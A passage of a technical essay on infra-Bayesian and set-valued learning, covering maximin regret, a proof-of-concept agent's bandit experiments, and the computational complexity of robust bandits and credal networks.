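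Set-valued hypotheses don't help if the prior has the same bias. The learner reasons that an unconstrained nature would have shown it 1s instead of Morse code, so the code must come from a hypothesis that forces nature to keep the promises it makes in the code. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might fix this for both kinds of learner, because keeping a promise is no simpler than doing the reverse. Solomonoff induction learns rules that govern only some of the bits, but the essay leaves open whether an agent that acts on such a prior and cares about distant rewards would also resist the messages. The set-valued learner does avoid the mistake if one of its hypotheses fits the code closely. If the code uses fifty 1s in every hundred bits, the hypothesis "at most fifty 1s in every hundred" is enough, because nature then loses nothing by sending the code.

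### Better luck than the hypotheses allow

All three tests depend on the gap between what a hypothesis allows and what actually happens. The essay shows that when the gap is large, a learner can ignore something it has already learned without incurring regret. Suppose the learner knows that touching a hot stove adds a loss of 1, and its hypothesis allows the weather to cause any loss up to 5 per day. Never touching the stove guarantees an average loss of at most 5. If the weather actually causes a loss of 3 per day, the learner can touch the stove every day, lose 4 per day, and still have no maximin regret.

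A learner that touched the stove forever after one sunny day would lose the guarantee, because nature could follow that day with storms. But if it touches the stove only when good weather has saved it more loss than its burns have added so far, its average loss stays at or below 5 whatever nature does. The guarantee therefore lets the learner waste unexplained good luck on needless burns. Hindsight regret would count every burn, since never touching the stove would have been better on the same days. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that the worst-case value is an easier benchmark than the best hypothesis in hindsight.

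In a comment on the essay, Kosoy replied that an agent touching the stove is exploring, which any learner must do, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. The essay's author answered that the learner in the example had already burned its hand many times, and that the weather shouldn't change what it had learned. Kosoy accepted that a regret bound alone doesn't rule out the behaviour, but she expects natural algorithms to touch the stove only if it makes sense under some plausible hypothesis.

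Kosoy also looked for a stricter requirement that would forbid wasting good luck. A policy is robustly optimal for a hypothesis if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when the hypothesis includes a little noise. Noise makes good luck possible even against a hostile nature, so a policy that wastes it does worse. But several set-valued hypotheses can be true at once, and their robustly optimal policies can conflict. In Kosoy's example, observation $q$ adds a loss of 1 and action $b$ adds a loss of 0.1, while observation $p$ and action $a$ add none. If the hypothesis allows nature to do anything, always taking $a$ is the only robustly optimal policy. Under a narrower hypothesis, though, taking $b$ after seeing $p$ might lead to another $p$, which would make $b$ the right choice. She tentatively concludes that a learner with a rich enough prior never finishes learning that touching a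 stove is bad, because touching it might always help in some way the learner hasn't discovered.

This justifies occasional tests. It doesn't justify a burn every day, which the regret bound also permits.

### Capping the average loss

One repair is to add, for many values of $c$, the hypothesis that the stove burns and the average loss from everything else is at most $c$. With $c=3$, the credit in the weather example disappears. But each hypothesis must specify the period the average covers, and according to the essay, every choice of period has a problem.

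A hypothesis could instead set a minimum average over fixed blocks, such as at least 35 good days in every 100. But if good and bad weather come in runs that double in length, like the coin flips for which Laplace's rule failed, some bad run will eventually be longer than any given block. Every hypothesis of this kind is then false, and the learner is left with the one that allows anything.

The average could instead cover the learner's whole life. But the hypothesis would then change with the lifespan, and a class is learnable only if regret on each fixed hypothesis vanishes as the lifespan grows. The essay illustrates the problem with a stove that burns the learner for half a lifetime of touches and then turns things to gold. Testing this hypothesis takes half the learner's life, and ignoring it may mean missing the gold. If the number of burns were fixed at 10,000, a learner with a long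 enough life could run the test with little loss.

A cap on the running total may be a third option that the essay misses. Under this hypothesis, the total loss from the weather by day $n$ is at most $cn$, for every $n$. The hypothesis doesn't mention the lifespan, and it holds through the doubling runs. If the runs start with a good day, bad days never make up more than two thirds of the days so far, so $c=3.33$ works. The cap has two drawbacks. Nature's unused allowance can grow without limit, so tracking it takes infinitely many states, and Kosoy's learnability theorem covers only finitely many. Some credit also remains, because the weather usually causes less loss than the cap allows.

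### A working agent

In 2026, researchers built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It updates its hypotheses with the offset rule and picks the policy with the best worst case from a finite list. As a check, they gave it a single hypothesis with no sets, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits.

They then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change every round by an unknown mechanism. The chance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of paying 1. They compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one corner of these ranges. Only one of the four corners, with 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, favours arm 1. The expected payoff per round from arm 1 can be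 up to 0.5 lower than from arm 2, while the expected payoff from arm 2 can be at most 0.3 lower than from arm 1.

This is a weak comparison, as the designers partly concede, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The agent also never learns. If arm 1 paid with probability 0.7 in every round and arm 2 with probability 0.4, the agent's expected loss over 10,000 rounds, relative to always choosing arm 1, would be 3,000. The adversarial bandit algorithm Exp3 would lose at most about 312, but the researchers didn't include it in the comparison.

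The agent also solved Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes below that. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative experiment used a two-armed bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm was which but none over whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents gave the risky world a fixed prior probability, and the ones in the table always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

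| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

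These figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. Pulling the trapped arm then costs 9.6 per round on average compared with the other arm, while avoiding a safe arm that pays more costs 0.4. Caution is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a risky world is above

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+9.6}=0.04.$$

A Bayesian who gave the risky world a prior of 5% should thus also avoid the higher-reward arm, without needing a set of models. The experiment shows that worst-case planning protects against a prior that is wrong by a factor of 99. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm almost every time. The 95th percentile leaves out these rare risky worlds, in which the Bayesian's regret is around 600. Even with them included, the Bayesian's average regret should be below 10, compared with about 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

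The designers say that their implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses, finitely many outcomes, and problems without states, in which an action can't change the agent's later situation. That excludes most of the cases where infra-Bayesianism is supposed to have an advantage over simpler methods. They also report that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

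### When declining the tickets pays

The two-coin example shows more exactly when caution helps. Tickets on heads or tails cost 0.55, and the chance of heads stays between 0.4 and 0.6. A maximin learner that knows only this interval declines every ticket. A stacking learner combines the 0.4 and 0.6 coins to fit the past tosses, so its forecast is the share of heads so far, limited to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. It buys a ticket when it expects a profit from that forecast.

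| Chance of heads over 10,000 tosses | Stacking earns on average | Declining earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | about $-5$ | 0 |
| Always 0.6 | about 497 | 0 |
| 0.6 for 5,000 tosses, then 0.4 | about 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 whenever the learner is about to buy heads, otherwise 0.6 | about $-375$ | 0 |

Against a fair coin, stacking buys only about 100 tickets, all because of early noise. After a single switch from 0.6 to 0.4, it loses its profit of about 250 during the next 1,700 tosses or so and then stops buying. Declining has a large advantage only in the last row, where the coin responds to the learner. Even there, Hedge would lose at most 74 on average, provided that no toss can depend on the random choice Hedge makes for it. So in this example, keeping the set is worthwhile only if the environment reacts to the learner's actual choices instead of just its probabilities.

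Maximin can also miss a certain gain. At a price of 0.45, a maximin learner turns down either ticket on its own. If a seller offers heads and later tails for the same toss, a learner that judges each offer separately therefore misses a sure 0.10. A learner that plans its whole policy can avoid this. If the second offer will come with probability $s$, buying heads and then tails has a worst-case expected gain of $-0.05+0.15s$, so the learner buys the first ticket when $s$ is above one third. An infra-Bayesian learner plans in this way, but it declines the first ticket if it leaves open whether the second offer will come.

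### An experiment that could decide

The trap experiment gave the Bayesian either the right prior or a very wrong one. A more decisive test would fix each learner's hypotheses and computing budget first, then have other people design the environments, so that no learner's hypotheses are likely to include the true environment. It would compare an infra-Bayesian agent, a Bayesian with a modest prior weight on danger, a stacking learner and an adversarial algorithm such as Exp3. Kosoy and Pathak's learner runs in polynomial time on problems with linear rewards, so set-valued learners could compete on more than toy problems.

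The unmodelled part should react to the learner's actions in some environments and not in others. The experimenters would record each learner's average reward and its reward in the worst 1% of runs. If a single prior, chosen in advance, did as well as the set-valued learner in the worst runs and better on average, a cautious prior would be enough to get the benefit of worst-case planning. If every such prior failed in some reactive environment where the set-valued learner kept its guarantee, the sets would provide a benefit that a single prior can't. The environments that don't react to the learner would also show how often conditions are so favourable that the guarantee is worthless, and whether real algorithms then fail to take advantage of them.

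## Which of these learners can be computed

Both sides of the dispute appeal to limited computation. Supporters of set-valued hypotheses recommend them for learners that can't simulate their world, and supporters of logical induction recommend it for reasoners that can't finish their proofs. Neither argument works if the recommended method needs more computation than its user has. Solomonoff induction and reflective oracles both need too much, so the useful comparison is between the remaining methods.

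### Why polynomial time isn't enough

Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A learner's running time may also grow with the number of rounds $T$, because more rounds bring more data. This leaves a loophole known as Pitt's delaying trick.

Suppose a problem has $d$ parameters, and a good learner needs $2^d$ computation steps before each choice. A second learner acts at random for the first $2^d$ rounds and then switches to the good method. After the switch, $2^d$ is at most the number of rounds so far, $T$, so the second learner's running time is polynomial in $T$. Its regret per round still tends to zero as $T$ grows, because the random phase has a fixed length. But with $d=100$, that phase lasts about $10^{30}$ rounds.

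Kosoy and Pathak close the loophole by requiring a rate. Their learners must satisfy

$$R_T\le P(s)\,T^{1-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the length of the problem's description, $P$ is a polynomial and $\alpha$ is a fixed number above zero. The average regret then falls below any $\varepsilon$ within $(P(s)/\varepsilon)^{1/\alpha}$ rounds, which is a polynomial number. The delayed learner fails this test. Halfway through its random phase its regret is proportional to $2^d$, but with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the bound allows only $P(s)$ times about $2^{d/2}$.

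### What each learner does in a round

| Learner | Work in each round | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 with $k$ actions | Draw an action and update its weight | In proportion to $k$ |
| Bayes mixture of $N$ hypotheses, or Hedge with $N$ experts | Update every weight | In proportion to $N$ |
| Robust Universal Estimator with $N$ set-valued hypotheses | Compute a forecast, then find the nearest member of every set | $N$ optimisation problems, plus one for each action's forecast |
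| Bayes-optimal plan for $k$ arms that pay 1 or 0, over $T$ pulls | Look up the best arm in a table made in advance | $\binom{T+2k}{2k}$ table entries |
| Logical inductor | Search for prices at which the pool of traders gains almost nothing | No stated bound |
| Kosoy and Pathak's learner | Play the current arm, and choose a new one when a block ends | Polynomial in the dimensions and $T$ |

A Bayes mixture and the estimator of Appel and Kosoy both update every hypothesis in every round. The estimator's updates take more computation, but its optimisation problems are convex, so standard methods can solve them. The number of hypotheses is a larger difficulty, because computation grows with that number while the error bounds grow only with its logarithm.

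For linear hypotheses with ten unknown parameters, Appel and Kosoy's formula allows up to $8{,}001^{10}$, or about $10^{39}$, hypotheses in a grid with spacing 0.1, even when the other constants in the formula are 1. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 90, so the learner could in theory become accurate quite soon, but no computer could store its weights. A Bayesian using a grid over ten parameters has the same problem, but can sometimes avoid the grid. Laplace's rule, for example, keeps two counts instead of a weight for each of infinitely many possible coins.

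Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for robust decision processes is inefficient. They mention a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ for games in which the learner sees its opponent's actions, but they consider this assumption unnatural for their purposes.

Planning takes a lot of computation even with a sharp prior. For two arms and 100 pulls, the Bayes-optimal table has about 4.6 million entries, one for each possible record of successes and failures. For ten arms it has about $3\times10^{22}$. If the arms are independent and the learner discounts future rewards at a constant rate, it can use the Gittins index to treat each arm separately, but general problems have no such shortcut. The infra-Bayesian rule is no easier to optimise, because it also compares whole policies.

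The logical induction algorithm finds each day's prices by brute force. It checks possible lists of prices, one by one, against every truth assignment to the sentences the traders want to buy or sell. Thirty sentences can have more than a billion truth assignments, and there are about $10^{31}$ price lists even if every price is a multiple of 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues say the running time is "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and prices. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also can't meet a requirement like Kosoy and Pathak's, since no computable function bounds how long a theorem's price takes to approach 1.

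### A growing ellipsoid

In Kosoy and Pathak's robust linear bandits, each arm $x$ and each outcome $y$ is a point in a ball, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations $Cy+Bx+d=0$ on the average outcome, and nature may choose any distribution whose average satisfies them. Their learner runs in polynomial time and has maximin regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on $\sqrt T$, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require it.

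The paper first presents a simpler learner with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. It combines each arm $x$ and its average outcome $y$ into one vector, $(1,x,y)$. The true equations confine these vectors to a subspace, which the learner approximates by an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$.

1. For each arm $x$, take as possible average outcomes all $y$ for which $(1,x,y)$ lies in the ellipsoid.
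2. If some arm has no possible outcome, choose it. Otherwise choose the arm with the highest worst-case reward over its possible outcomes.
3. Play that arm for $n$ rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the resulting vector lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it. Return to step 1.

Suppose the arm $x$ and the outcome $y$ are numbers between $-1$ and 1, the reward is $y$, and under the true hypothesis $y$ averages $x/2$. With a million rounds, each block has 10,000 rounds and the starting radius is 0.01. Every vector $(1,x,y)$ is longer than this radius, so no arm has a possible outcome yet. The learner tries $x=0$, $x=1$ and $x=-1$, and observes averages close to 0, 0.5 and $-0.5$. After these three blocks every arm has possible outcomes, and apart from noise these outcomes all lie within 0.01 of $x/2$. The learner then plays $x=1$.

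Kosoy's earlier algorithm for imprecise bandits shrinks a set of hypotheses, while this one enlarges a set of things nature might do. The learner is optimistic because it mostly plans for behaviour it has already seen. If the outcome had a second component that the hypothesis left open, the ellipsoid would extend in that component's direction only after nature had used that direction.

As long as block averages stay inside the ellipsoid, the learner's average reward is at most about $1/\sqrt n$ below the best guarantee. When an average falls outside it, the learner may lose a whole block's reward, but the update then increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least 40%, which can happen only about $\log n$ times. The total regret is therefore of order $n\log n+T/\sqrt n$, and choosing $n=T^{2/3}$ balances the two terms.

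The hard part is choosing the arm, which requires maximising a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves one quadratic problem with a small, fixed number of quadratic constraints. Daniel Bienstock found a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems. A ball counts as one constraint, whatever its dimension.

The faster learner considers every outcome in the ball, but adds a penalty to the reward of outcomes that don't fit the ellipsoid, so that nature rarely benefits from choosing them. It ends a block once the misfit of the average outcome, multiplied by the number of rounds in the block, reaches a threshold, rather than after a fixed number of rounds, so a large surprise ends a block after a few rounds. Over a million rounds, the regret falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak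 credit this improvement to the language model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

### Small changes that make learning hard

Kosoy and Pathak also prove that learning becomes NP-hard under several modest generalisations. Most of the proofs concern planning, the problem of finding the best arm when the hypothesis is known. If planning is hard, learning is too, because an efficient learner could be used to plan. The planner simulates nature by answering each arm the learner chooses with nearly the worst permitted outcome. After enough rounds, it picks one of the learner's past arms at random, and that arm is close to optimal with probability at least two thirds.

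- Outcomes may lie in a simplex, the set of all probability vectors of a given length, instead of a ball. Finding the best arm can then require solving maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's points into two groups with as many lines as possible between them.
- Arms may lie in a polytope, a shape with flat faces. A cube in 50 dimensions has only 100 faces but about $10^{15}$ corners, and each corner can represent one way to split 50 points. The problem stays easy if the arms form a simplex, since the learner can run Exp3 on its few corners.
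- The equations may multiply the arm by the outcome. A chain of such equations can make the average outcome a product of three of the arm's coordinates, and the best arm then reveals the size of a graph's largest clique.
- Planning may be easy while learning is hard. In their example, each hypothesis is a group of $k$ points, and its best arm is the same group. Nature shows the same graph in every round, which is consistent with every hypothesis whose group is a clique in that graph. To have low regret, the learner has to find a clique itself.

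All of these results except the third count against sets. In the first two cases, nature's freedom to choose causes the difficulty. A sharp hypothesis that made the average outcome linear in the arm would also make the reward linear, and the best arm would be easy to find. In the third case, the equations leave only one possible average outcome for each arm, so an ordinary bandit with the same averages would be just as hard. In the last case, the difficulty again comes from what the hypothesis leaves open. If the hypothesis fixed every line in the graph, the first outcome would reveal the group.

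### Networks of probabilities and networks of intervals

A belief network avoids a long list of hypotheses by building one large distribution from small tables of probabilities, but exact updating can still be slow. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) notes that computing the probability of a single variable is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) calls probabilistic inference "a computational nightmare" and recommends probabilistic circuits, which compute probabilities through a network of sums and products structured to keep exact inference fast. This restriction makes the class of models smaller, and so more likely to exclude the true distribution.

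A credal network replaces each probability in a Bayesian network's tables with an interval or a larger credal set. Cozman and Mauá (2020) explain in *Credal Networks* that the lowest probability of an event always occurs at some combination of the sets' extreme points. A chain of 20 yes/no variables has 39 intervals and therefore about 550 billion combinations, each an ordinary Bayesian network. In a simple chain, a program can work one step at a time to find the combination that gives the lowest probability, but this often doesn't work in other networks.

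The amount of computation also depends on how independence is defined for sets of distributions. Strong independence requires the variables to be independent in every extreme distribution of the set. Epistemic irrelevance requires only that learning one variable leaves the probability interval for the other unchanged. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two variables, each of which is 0 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The lowest probability that they are equal is 1/2 under strong independence and 5/11 under epistemic irrelevance, because epistemic irrelevance allows distributions in which the variables are slightly correlated.

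| Shape of the network | Ordinary | Credal, strong independence | Credal, epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states, predicting the last one | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree | Polynomial | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| No loops, but several parents allowed | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Loops | PP-complete | NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete | NP<sup>PP</sup>-hard |

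A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of all truth assignments satisfy a formula. NP<sup>PP</sup> adds a search in which checking each candidate means solving such a problem. Cozman and Mauá's *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks* places inference in ordinary networks in PP, and inference in credal networks with strong independence in NP<sup>PP</sup>.

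Computing with a set of models is not always harder than computing with one. If every variable is yes/no and the network has no loops, the 2U algorithm finds exact bounds in polynomial time under strong independence. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) also notes that credal inference falls into the same complexity classes as finding the most probable explanation of evidence in an ordinary network, so Bayesians who look for that explanation face a similar search. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) argues that epistemic irrelevance, a weaker notion of independence, makes many hard problems feasible, but concedes that its bounds may be too wide to be useful.

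In practice, learners usually approximate. *CREPO* (2021) describes a popular method that replaces the search with a series of linear programs and ordinary network calculations. If the search stops before reaching the worst combination, the interval is too narrow, and the learner loses the guarantee that motivated the set. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) maintains that approximations and parallel computing make credal methods practical for large datasets. Its example is a neural network with interval weights that makes predictions faster than a variational Bayesian one. This shows that sets can be practical to compute with, but it compares two approximations and doesn't change the difference in how much computation the exact methods need.

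### The cost of a missing truth

The results on networks favour sharp beliefs, but they concern calculations inside a model assumed to be right. Sharp learners lose some of this advantage when none of their models is true. A halfspace sorts examples into two classes by whether a weighted sum of their features exceeds a threshold. If some halfspace classifies every example correctly, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. If none does, finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak cite work on halfspaces as evidence that agnostic learning can be intractable where realizable learning is easy.

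On present results, limited computation doesn't favour either learners that keep sets of models or learners that don't overall. Inference takes less computation with sharp hypotheses, and so does planning in linear problems. But both kinds of learner include efficient ones for environments that no sharp hypothesis describes. Exp3 needs only one weight per action, and Tian and colleagues' algorithm for games with a hidden opponent also meets Kosoy and Pathak's standard of efficiency without storing any credal sets. Kosoy and Pathak's own learner handles infinitely many arms by storing a single matrix that describes the ellipsoid.

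All three replace a long list of hypotheses with a short summary of the data, and each summary depends on special structure. How much computation a learner needs therefore depends more on whether such a summary exists than on whether its hypotheses are sets. Few such summaries are known so far for set-valued hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak's equations, like Kosoy's earlier ones, can't express an interval for a coin's chance of heads.
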